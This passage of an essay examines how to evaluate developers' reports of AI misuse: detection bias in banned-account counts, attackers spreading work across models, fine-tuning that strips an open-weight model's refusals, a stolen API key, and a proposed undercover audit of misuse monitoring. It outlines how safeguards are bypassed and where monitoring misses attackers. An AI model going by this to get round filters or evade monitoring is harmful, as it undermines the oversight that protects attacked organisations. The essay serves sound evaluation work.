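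That is a share of the accounts Anthropic caught. Suppose 500 accounts write malware and another 500 only look up information about targets. If Anthropic catches 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, malware writers will make up 80% of the banned accounts but only half of the accounts misusing the model.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) describes the same problem with driverless cars. A company that reports more crashes may have driven more miles or driven on harder roads. The company usually has the best mileage records, but it also has a stake in the result. For AI misuse, the equivalent of mileage is the number of people who tried to misuse the model, which even the developer doesn't know.

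One developer's logs cover only part of an attacker's operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. If they run an open model on their own computers, its developer has no logs of that use. Outsiders can therefore examine an open model's abilities more fully than a closed model's, but its use is harder for anyone to track, including its developer.

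### Whether the safeguards hold

Outsiders can find out for themselves what an open-weight model can do. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with a modest amount of extra training, so anyone with the necessary skill and computers could do the same.

For a closed model, evaluators need both tests and the developer's records. A tester can prove that the filters have a hole by finding one prompt that gets past them, but real attackers may gain access in other ways. In another case from Anthropic's report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A tester testing prompts from an ordinary account wouldn't have examined that route.

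The developer's records include misuse only if someone notices it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's own detection tools, outside intelligence partners and public sources among the ways it finds misuse. Evaluators could help estimate how much these methods miss. For example, they might open 100 accounts, behave like attackers, and find that the company's monitoring caught 60. If it caught real attackers at the same rate, 832 banned accounts would imply about 1,390 attacker accounts in total. The true number would probably be higher, because real attackers are probably harder to catch than people imitating them.

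The evaluators would need the company's permission, and the monitoring staff couldn't know about the test beforehand. Afterwards, the evaluators would have to tell the company which accounts were theirs so that it could exclude them from its own count. The estimate would also go out of date. Anthropic updated its filters for the most dangerous users after analysing the 832 accounts, so a detection rate from before the update might no longer apply.
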